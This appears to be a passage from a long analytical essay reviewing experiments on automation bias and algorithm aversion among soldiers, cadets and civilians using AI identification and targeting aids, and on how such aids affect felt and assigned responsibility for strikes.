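An experiment with soldiers gives some support to the idea that people consult an aid mainly when they can't see well. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) had 36 active-duty soldiers judge from camouflage whether a figure walking towards them in virtual reality was friendly or an enemy. In some trials, his camouflage blended the two sides' patterns. He started 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian. A box always surrounded the figure. In two of the three rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed an estimate of how likely he was to be an enemy. The estimate became more accurate as he approached.

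The 29 soldiers in the final analysis misjudged about 40 per cent of the figures who started far away and 30 per cent of those who started nearer. The estimate made little difference to errors overall, except for distant figures in unblended camouflage. With the box alone, soldiers were wrong in 18 per cent of their "enemy" judgements and 38 per cent of their "friendly" ones, a pattern that Gardony and colleagues attribute to caution about friendly fire. With the dots, the rates were 33 and 37 per cent. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the figure was hard to see.

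The evidence for this is thin. The 95 per cent intervals for the error rate on "enemy" judgements run from 6 to 34 per cent with the box alone and from 20 to 47 per cent with the dots, and overlap widely. If the change was real, the soldiers' "enemy" judgements were wrong more often when they had the estimate.

Poor image quality may matter only because it makes people doubt what they see. Holbrook's participants deferred most readily when they were unsure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pathology, the study of tissue samples. Participants who were more confident in their unaided decisions gave AI advice slightly less weight, though the result was borderline (p = 0.050).

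The September round of the Australian experiments used blurred footage to make participants less confident, but those who watched it were more confident than the August group. The labels were also no more informative than before, so even cadets who could barely make out the footage had nothing to gain from following them. The round was therefore a weak test of whether people rely more on a useful aid when images are poor.

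A clear view doesn't always protect people from a wrong aid. Skitka's students could read the gauges that contradicted their monitor. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't check all the relevant information, some check it but decide to believe the aid, and others look at the contradictory information without taking it in ("looking-but-not-seeing"). A gunner who has already read "rifle" might look straight at a camera without recognising it.

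Harder tasks do not always make people more dependent either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. The researchers expected complex tasks and interruptions to make both kinds of error more common, but found neither had any effect.

If clear images explain the Australian result, gunners with poor images should rely on labels more. Correct labels would then prevent more mistakes and incorrect ones would cause more. But this would happen only when gunners realised that they couldn't see well. Most of the cadets who shot the figure with the long-lensed camera probably didn't doubt what they saw, and a gunner who made the same mistake in the field might ignore a correct label just as they did.

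### Time to decide

There is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants made some AI-advised judgements under time pressure and others without time pressure. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, on a scale where 0 means keeping the original answer and 1 means adopting the AI's. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). With 28 participants, this implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 for the increase.

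The increase is small. If 6 points were added to the cadets' gap of 2.7 points with clear footage, the gap would still be below the 11 points the experiment could reliably detect. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a time limit would have to affect cadets much more strongly to make the null result significant.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied the assignment of Tomahawk missiles to missions. They analysed data from 16 participants, mostly MIT students, who could match missiles to missions by hand or ask the software for a workable but usually imperfect plan. In one of the two five-minute scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds of using the software more often were about twice as high in that scenario (95 per cent interval 1.16 to 3.42).

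The reversed orders gave participants extra work as well as less time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Asking the software for a plan also differs from believing a wrong label, which appears on the screen whether or not the gunner asks for it. Some participants refused to use software they knew to be imperfect, and others said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

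The cadets had neither a deadline nor anyone's life at stake, and other evidence also suggests that they would rely on labels more in the field. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven publications from 1993 to 2025 for the claim that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools, and treats the claim as secure enough to test a new measure of reliance against it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were more likely to reject an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. But they chose how long to take, so scepticism may have caused the delay. Participants with more at stake also deferred to wrong advice more often, although this was only a trend.

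The virtual-reality experiment with soldiers is a reason to doubt that time pressure would change the result much. In an earlier version, participants took 15.7 seconds on average to decide. Gardony and colleagues then started the distant figures closer, displayed a running score and added a small chance that an enemy would fire first. Average decision time fell to 3.3 seconds, but the software's estimate still had little effect on errors overall.

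### Warnings and early errors

The warning in the briefing is unlikely to explain much of the result by itself. Skitka's students and Holbrook's participants received similar warnings and still often followed wrong advice. Giving people an exact reliability figure for a combat identification aid worked better, but the cadets received no such figure.

The Australian briefing went further than an ordinary warning by listing correct and incorrect labels among the ways the clips would differ, so a cadet could have guessed that spotting incorrect labels was part of the test. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that news reports about AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and about the failings of chatbots such as ChatGPT, may have made participants distrustful before the study. But the participants who lost trust after the first mistake must have trusted the software at least a little until then.

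Mary Dzindolet and colleagues at Cameron University in Oklahoma found the same reaction in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). In their experiments, students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one. Students who learned why it might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. An army that explains a vision aid's weaknesses to make its gunners careful might therefore lead them to rely on it more.

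Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) later showed that people avoid forecasting algorithms after seeing them err. One of their tasks was to rank American states by how many airline passengers had departed from them (described in Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*). Nobody can check such a forecast by looking at it, whereas the cadets could compare each label with the object on the screen.

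The cadets also met errors almost immediately. If each of them saw four correct and four incorrect labels in random order, the first incorrect label would have come at position 1.8 on average, and they would have made more than three quarters of their labelled decisions after seeing the software fail. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected its users more strongly than its reliable performance did, so a few correct labels afterwards may not have restored the cadets' trust.

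The cadets received no feedback, so the many who mistook the camera for a rifle would have taken a correct "camera" label for another error. The labels that could have prevented the most wrongful shots therefore probably made these cadets trust the software less.

People don't always stop relying on an aid that makes repeated errors. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, an earlier experiment by Dzindolet's group, 91 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides, with no aid or with one that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Over-reliance on the aid was more common than under-reliance (0.27 against 0.13), whatever the aid's reliability. If those figures are the students' error rates when the aid was wrong and when it was right, their accuracy differed by 14 points between the two cases, compared with 2.7 for the cadets with clear footage.

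The least reliable aid in that experiment was wrong on about 90 slides, which gave students plenty of chances to lose trust. But if an aid marks a camouflaged soldier and the viewer can't find him, either of them could be wrong. The mistake is much more obvious when a phone is labelled "gun" in a clear picture. Errors probably reduce trust only when people notice them, so the clear footage may have reduced reliance both by making the labels less necessary and by making the wrong ones easier to spot.

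If trust did collapse during the session, the average over all 12 clips would conceal it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of an aid into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what the aid does the first time a person uses it, and the habituation effect is the change that repeated use brings. A positive immediate effect and a negative habituation effect can cancel out. Wang and Baiocchi also show that switching the aid on and off between decisions gives biased estimates if people's behaviour is changing during the experiment. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this kind of change. A cadet who noticed a wrong label in the second clip could still be suspicious during the fifth, where the label was correct, or the sixth, which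 had no label.

The existing Australian data could provide a rough check. No cadet had seen a wrong label before the first labelled clip, so comparing decisions on correctly and incorrectly labelled first clips would show whether the cadets relied on the software at the start. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues don't report decisions by their order. With 81 cadets, about 40 would have seen each kind of label first, so the comparison would usually detect a gap only if it were about 27 percentage points or more.

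### Aids that are rarely wrong

People can show a larger gap than that when an aid's first suggestions are correct. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

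| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating, right suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The same gap, used as a measure of reliance, was close to zero in the Australian experiments. The good start may have contributed to the radiologists' gap, but no group saw wrong suggestions first, so the size of its contribution is unknown. The radiologists were also grading how suspicious a mammogram looked, and a slightly wrong grade is harder to recognise than a phone labelled "gun" in the cadets' task.

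Manzey and colleagues describe two experiments from 2008 that bear more directly on the effect of an aid's good record. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 per cent in the other. Those who followed it had generally not checked the aid's diagnoses properly, especially if they had never seen it fail, for example in training. Only a minority of them had checked all the necessary information before following the wrong diagnosis, so most could have found the error by checking.

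Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulated command task to test what happens when generally useful advice is wrong. According to Manzey and colleagues, accurate advice improved people's decisions, but inaccurate advice made their decisions less accurate than those of people who worked without an aid. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a specific decision instead of only supplying information. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar difference among pilots whose aid either only identified where ice had formed or also recommended a response.

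The Australian labels only supplied information, so a system that recommends targets might have a stronger effect, but the evidence is mixed. In their own experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found equal automation bias whether the aid diagnosed a fault, recommended repairs or carried them out.

The reliability of the labels is the strongest reason to expect a different result in the field. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80 per cent of the time. About five in six participants would still see a wrong label among their first eight. If the labels were right 99 per cent of the time, only about one in 13 participants would see one that early. A gunner using such an aid would see 99 correct labels, on average, before the first wrong one, and might have stopped checking by then.

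Relying more on a better aid does not necessarily lead to more mistakes in total. If an aid gets 1 label in 100 wrong and gunners follow 60 per cent of its errors, it causes 0.6 mistakes per 100 labels. An aid that gets 20 in 100 wrong causes one mistake per 100 labels even if gunners follow only 5 per cent of its errors. The better aid causes fewer mistakes, but gunners are 12 times as likely to follow each of its errors.

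Gunners could also learn to distrust a fielded aid if its errors come early. If they first use it in terrain unlike its training data, they may see it fail repeatedly and, like the cadets, start to ignore it. Gunners who train with it on a familiar range may instead see almost no errors, then deploy to a place where it is much less reliable.

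## Whether military personnel rely on AI advice differently from civilians

Much of the evidence that people follow wrong advice comes from civilians, such as Skitka's students and Holbrook's online participants. Soldiers may respond differently. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers might defer to AI more than civilians do, because they expect to fight at high speed and may know too little about AI to see its limits. Or they might defer less, because they train with military technology and know that lives may one day depend on how well they use it.

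### Nine thousand civilians and an aircraft

The West Point cadets' aircraft task comes from an earlier survey of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Japan and Australia. In Russia and China, they sampled only city residents.

Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten scored rounds that followed, the researchers limited the time and obscured some of the aircraft's features, hiding one entirely in the hardest pictures. Each round had one of nine conditions, chosen at random. Eight varied the adviser's source, its level of testing and whether its advice was right. An adviser with extensive testing was therefore right no more often than one still in training, though participants could not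 know this. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn mostly counted how often people changed their answers. To measure whether the changes helped, they scored a switch from a wrong answer to a right one as 100 and a switch from right to wrong as 0, so the average is the percentage of switches that helped. This average leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, including people who refused correct advice, whereas the West Point paper counts refusals too.

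Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The averages for each condition don't show a general preference for the algorithm or the human. People followed the extensively tested human more often than the extensively tested algorithm, but the algorithm in training more often than the human in training. In one regression, switching was 4.5 percentage points higher with AI advice, but the comparison group appears to include the 10,000 or so rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. Including those rounds would create a gap of about 4.6 points even if people had followed both sources equally often.

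Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that reliance on the algorithm varied with people's background in AI. They measured this background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to distrust the algorithm, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it about right. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate of switching rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

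The fall in the switching rate at the top of the index is doubtful. The published coefficients give a rate of 16 per cent only at a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, they give about 19 per cent, close to the rate at the bottom of the index. The average score was 0.23, so few people came near 0.86. A lower switching rate would also show better judgement only if the switches people avoided were harmful.

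The share of switches after AI advice that were helpful is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. A person who is right half the time and switches indiscriminately would score 50 per cent.

Skill at the task also affected reliance. People who got every practice round right switched in 18 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, while those who got none right switched in over 25 per cent. The most skilled people followed the extensively tested algorithm about 20 per cent of the time and the extensively tested analyst about 24 per cent of the time. They apparently discounted the algorithm slightly, although its description and accuracy were the same as the analyst's.

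### The West Point comparison

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public, arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

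The study had two competing hypotheses, that cadets would show more automation bias than civilians and that they would show less. A third hypothesis was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than civilians, because military training teaches people to use decision aids.

| | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
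| "Automation bias" | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted automation bias when the AI was wrong (95% interval) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) |

The percentages in the last row are about twice those in the "automation bias" row because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, which supports the second hypothesis.

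Even the last row understates how persuasive the AI was, because a wrong recommendation can mislead only someone who began with the right answer. If the AI was wrong in half the rounds and people did as well as they had in practice, civilians had about 414 correct answers that the AI contradicted, and cadets had 199. On those assumptions, civilians gave up a correct answer in roughly a third of these cases and cadets in a tenth. Holbrook's participants were also civilians, but they deferred to the robot in most disagreements. They had to rely on a fading memory, whereas the people judging aircraft could consult a guide. Being able to check the AI's advice may therefore matter as much as being in the military.

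### What could explain the cadets' lower rate

The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, where guessing would give 50 per cent, even though they had no time limit and received feedback after every round. Many may not have understood the task or tried very hard. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and may change an answer for no reason. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the cadets' greater effort or skill rather than a better attitude to AI.

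Kahn and colleagues tried to account for this with a regression that included practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were still about 0.39 times those of civilians, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.19 to 0.81. But a score based on five practice rounds is a crude measure of ability and does not reflect how hard people tried later.

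The regression also gives little support to the idea that AI education protected the cadets. They scored higher than the civilians on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but neither background nor trust predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets' opinions don't clearly explain the difference either. They were more excited about AI than the civilians but less inclined to think it more accurate than people, and the two groups' overall trust scores were almost the same (0.61 and 0.59).

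The cadets were also all Americans, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue correctly that the task had not changed, but people's expectations of an algorithm may have changed. The cadets had also applied to West Point and passed its selection before their training began. Without random assignment to military training, the comparison can't separate the effects of that training from differences that existed beforehand.

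The sample is also limited. The course was compulsory, so it covered cadets from every field of study, but fewer than half of those invited took part. Participants were about 23 on average and were not yet officers. An experienced targeting officer might be more sceptical of AI advice, or might trust it more after years with a system that was nearly always right.

### A problem with the aversion figures

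Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets were no less averse than civilians. This counts against their third hypothesis, but the published numbers don't measure aversion as the paper defines it.

Aversion is supposed to mean refusing correct advice that contradicts one's first answer. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258. For 229 of those to be cases of aversion, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer almost nine times in ten, although they had been right 77 per cent of the time in practice. The 229 almost certainly include rounds in which a cadet had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. The civilian count, 718 refusals in about 796 rounds with correct advice, has the same problem.

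With that method of counting, any group that seldom switches will appear averse in nearly half its rounds. The similar rates of 45.1 and 44.4 per cent are therefore no evidence that the groups were equally averse, and the third hypothesis remains untested. The true rates can't be calculated from the totals. The cadets accepted 29 corrections if the AI was right in 258 of their rounds, but only 11 if it was right in 240.

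The automation bias figures may have this fault to a lesser degree. If the researchers counted every change of answer after wrong advice as automation bias, they included people who switched away from a wrong answer that matched the AI's advice. Few people have a reason to do that, but a civilian clicking at random might do it.

### Testing mattered more to cadets than the source

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, a significant difference. The rates were almost the same for an AI adviser (6.5 per cent) and a human one (6.1 per cent). Neither difference was significant among young civilians.

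These rates are about half those in the paper's summary tables, which list switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for young civilians. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

A rough calculation from the lower rates puts cadets' switching rate with AI advice between 1.7 points below and 2.5 points above their rate with human advice. This range excludes a large preference for either source in this task. The cadets who followed bad advice seem to have deferred to an adviser with good credentials rather than to a machine as such.

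Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater reliance on extensively tested advisers as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but it didn't help them follow the right advice, because the extensively tested advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others. If an army tells its gunners that a vision aid has passed extensive tests, they may rely on it more, even in places where those tests don't apply.

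### The Israeli experiments on approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study, reached a different result in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published it online in July. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

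In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky appears to describe the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. By his account, participants approved strikes more readily on the word of human intelligence officers than on the output of a decision-support system, but this gap closed once they had more detail to go on. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

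His summary and the abstract give the direction of these effects but not the approval rates, so they do not show how large the effects were. "Algorithm aversion" could describe a fall in approval from 80 to 75 per cent, with most participants still approving what the AI recommended, or a fall from 80 to 30 per cent, with most refusing to act on it.

### Less approval is not worse judgement

Neither account describes scenarios with a known right answer, and the decision to approve a strike often has none. An officer has to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and Shereshevsky notes that the law leaves broad discretion in doing so. Two conscientious officers can therefore reach different decisions from the same facts.

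In an invented example, participants approve 70 of 100 strikes based on intelligence from humans, but only 60 when identical intelligence comes from an AI. The ten additional refusals would be lost legitimate strikes if the targets were real commanders whose deaths would justify the expected harm, but they would have prevented wrongful attacks if the system had misidentified the targets. Because the difference in approval is the same in both cases, it shows that participants accepted the AI's intelligence less readily, but not that their judgement was worse.

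The larger gap for strikes with high collateral damage doesn't require an irrational dislike of machines either. Let q be the probability that the intelligence is right, M the value of hitting the intended target, and H the expected civilian harm. If an officer could put M and H on one scale, a simple rule would be to approve the strike when

q × M > H, or equivalently q > H/M

Suppose the officer thinks that human intelligence is right 95 per cent of the time and the AI's 90 per cent.

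| Expected harm as a share of the target's value (H/M) | Human intelligence | AI intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.92 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.97 | Refuse | Refuse |

A five-point difference in how reliable people believe the AI to be doesn't affect the decision when the expected harm is low, but it determines the decision when the harm is almost as great as the value of the target. Real officers don't calculate like this, but the example shows that people who care about civilian harm could produce the reported pattern by being slightly less sure of the AI.

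Whether participants should have been less sure depends on how accurate the system had been. A participant who had read that about one in ten of Lavender's nominations was wrong had some reason to discount a similar system, unless the experiment gave both sources the same record. The West Point design avoids part of this problem by describing the AI and the analyst in identical terms and using cases where it is known which of them was right.

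The finding of no automation bias also shows only that participants did not defer more to AI than to human analysts. They may still have deferred too much to both. If participants approved 80 per cent of mistaken strikes on an AI's advice and 85 per cent on an analyst's, the comparison would show aversion to the AI, even though they had followed most of its mistaken recommendations. To measure those errors, a study would need to include recommendations that participants could recognise as wrong.

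### What the explanations changed

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader commenting on Schneier's post says the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. If so, participants could examine some of the evidence themselves, as the gunner at the checkpoint can look at the labelled figure.

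This fits the reliability rule above. When an officer sees the underlying evidence, knowing the source adds less information, so approval of intelligence from AI and from human analysts should become more similar. But the gap can close because participants approve more of the AI's recommendations, which would increase the number of strikes, or because they approve fewer of the analyst's, which would reduce it.

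The explanations would improve judgement only if they helped people tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. An explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially in people who know little about AI. Telling Dzindolet's students why a detector might err had a similar effect.

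Another reason for caution is that the change in the gap could partly reflect differences between the participants. If only the second experiment included the detailed information, one group of people received it and a different group did not. The Australian researchers had the same problem when they recruited new cadets for the blurred footage.

The disappearance of a gap is also a null result, and the strength of that evidence depends on the sample. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, divided equally between the two sources, and each participant made one decision with an even chance of approval. The minimum detectable effect would be about 9 percentage points for the gap in one experiment and 12 for the change in the gap between experiments. Having each person make several decisions could make smaller effects detectable. Otherwise, a gap of 5 percentage points might remain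 despite the explanations but not be statistically significant.

### Identifying an aircraft and approving a strike

American cadets followed AI and human advice about equally, while the Israeli participants preferred human intelligence. The tasks were very different, so these results may not conflict.

| | West Point | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy | Approve a strike or not |
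| Known right answer | Yes | None described |
| Civilian harm at stake | Not part of the task | High in some scenarios |
| Measure | Changing an answer after advice | Willingness to approve |
| AI compared with human source | No significant difference | Less approval for AI |

The same people could produce both results. An officer might accept a computer's advice about the shape of a wing but want a human analyst's advice on a decision that will kill bystanders. The Israeli gap was greatest when the expected civilian harm was high, and an aircraft quiz involves no such harm. But the participants also differed in nationality and experience, so the stakes may not explain the difference in results. Testing that explanation would require the same people to do both tasks.

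The Israeli study also had no civilian group, according to its abstract, so it can show that these participants preferred a human source but not whether military personnel are more averse to AI than other people. The West Point experiment provides more direct evidence on that comparison, but its finding is based on 20 decisions by cadets to follow wrong advice.

The gunner has to identify an object, as the cadets did with the aircraft, and a mistake may kill someone, as in the Israeli scenarios. Neither experiment combined the two. The Australian cadets faced both in simulation and showed no significant response to the labels. No label was presented as coming from a human spotter, so their decisions don't show whether they would also have ignored a colleague.

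### Rapid approvals in Gaza

The Israeli finding does not necessarily conflict with the report that officers approved Lavender's nominations in about 20 seconds, although people who distrust a system would presumably take longer. The experiment compared two sources, while the report describes how quickly officers approved nominations from one. Officers could approve most AI nominations quickly and still approve a slightly higher share of those from human analysts.

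The rules officers worked under may also matter more than their opinion of the software. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. A commentary published by Georgia Tech (2026) likewise argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably contributed more than automation bias to excessive civilian deaths. Under such rules, an officer who would hesitate in an experiment may still approve the target.

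Participants in the experiment also knew whether their intelligence came from a person or a machine. Senior officers in Gaza may not have known this, since the reports that reached senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived, according to an article in the NZ Herald. People can't discount AI advice when they don't know they are receiving it, and the officials who acted on the mistaken report about the Chinese ship apparently didn't know either.

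Participants may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching them, and a survey can't reproduce the anger or exhaustion of a war. The reader who described the second experiment also reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that feeling is stronger in wartime, it could raise approval of both human and AI recommendations without changing the preference for human intelligence.

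Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more serious risk than deference. In his example, a human process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the human process's targets and only half of the AI system's, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the first and 25 a day from the second.

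## Whether the aid changes who feels and bears responsibility

An officer who approves a strike that software recommended might feel less responsible for the deaths that follow, and other people might blame him less. Investigators might also be unable to find out whether the recommendation made any difference. Any of these problems can occur without the others, though debates about AI in targeting often treat them as one. For example, a gunner who shoots a man carrying a camera may feel entirely to blame, while his colleagues blame the software for labelling the camera "rifle". The army may have no recording that shows whether any label was on the screen when he fired.

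### How an aid might shift responsibility

One worry is that an aid acts as a moral buffer, putting machinery and procedure between a person and a killing, so the person feels that the system authorised it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) compares this use of AI to a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation steps let leaders see violence as something the system approved rather than something they did. Dobos and colleagues describe pessimists who fear that a "responsibility gap" will weaken the ordinary soldier's self-restraint.

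For the buffer to cause deaths, the aid has to make people feel less responsible, and that has to change what they do. A gunner might feel less responsible and still take just as much care, because he doesn't want to kill a civilian, no matter who gets the blame.

Other critics worry that the operator will take the blame for a system he couldn't check. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a name from a database can't examine the correlations that produced it, but he is still the one who approved it. The gunner at the checkpoint can at least see the figure, but a court that can study a paused frame for a week might still judge him harshly for what he did in two seconds. Both worries could be true of the same person, who might feel insulated when he fires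 and be blamed afterwards.

Defence officials tend to reply that the law already settles the matter. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* opposes a ban on military AI and calls for armed forces to reassert the responsibility of human commanders, which it describes as inalienable. Oimann and Salatino (2024) report in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* that AI ethics scholars frequently propose command responsibility as a way to close the responsibility gap, while others think the gap can't be closed or doesn't exist.

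This reply usefully establishes who has to answer for a strike, but it has limits. In international criminal law, command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A detector that mislabels a camera commits no crime, and a gunner who reasonably believes the label may not commit one either, so the doctrine may not apply. A legal rule also can't determine how responsible the gunner feels or whether anyone kept a record.

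### Making people answer for accuracy

Skitka found that students who said they off-loaded responsibility onto the monitor made more errors. This fits the moral-buffer argument, but students who had made many errors might also have been readier to say that the monitor was in charge. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether responsibility affects errors in a simulated flight task. They told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others that they would have to account for different goals, then counted omission and commission errors.

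Student participants who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. This is more encouraging than Skitka's results for adding a second crew member or instructing people to verify. It also suggests that the benefit depends on what people have to answer for, so an army that judges its gunners by how fast they engage targets shouldn't expect the same benefit.

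An earlier conference paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), reported studies of accountability in two groups of people. The results depended on whether participants perceived themselves as accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that imposed accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

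The comparison between pilots who felt accountable and those who didn't is weak evidence that the feeling prevents errors, because careful pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable. The instruction may have worked on students and not on pilots because the pilots already expected to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's reminder added little. A trained gunner is probably more like the pilots than the students, since he already works under rules of engagement and could face a court martial. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but finds surprisingly little research on how accountability applies to modern technology.

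### How responsible Belgian cadets felt

These experiments tested whether raising accountability reduced errors. Researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and their colleagues instead measured whether an aid lowers the responsibility people feel.

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 Belgian cadets acted as drone operators watching a radar grid. Each grey square stood for ten allied soldiers, and a white square, when there was one, stood for an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies died. Attacking killed the enemy but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a risk of 10 to 50 per cent depending on their distance. For example, if 20 allies were at a 40 per cent risk, an attack would kill eight on average, so fewer would die if the cadet held fire.

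The cadets worked through three blocks of 45 decisions. In all three they could display a zone around the enemy. In one they also saw a scale showing the risk to allies, and in another they also got a yes-or-no recommendation. After each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers a similar drone task in which civilians and infrastructure were also at risk. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale.

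| | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| **2023:** zone only | 84.1 |
| **2023:** zone and risk scale | 71.7 |
| **2023:** zone and recommendation | 58.6 |
| **2025:** no AI | 75.2 |
| **2025:** AI recommendation | 69.1 |
| **2025:** 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| **2025:** 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

In both experiments people felt less responsible when they had more help. The 2025 drop is small, about 6 points on a scale 200 points long, and the published test result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. Salatino and colleagues also express it as a partial eta squared of 0.25, which by the usual conventions is a large effect. For a comparison of two conditions, that figure comes from the test statistic F and its error degrees of freedom, a number close to the sample size:

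partial eta squared = F / (F + error degrees of freedom) = 11.03 / (11.03 + 33) = 0.25

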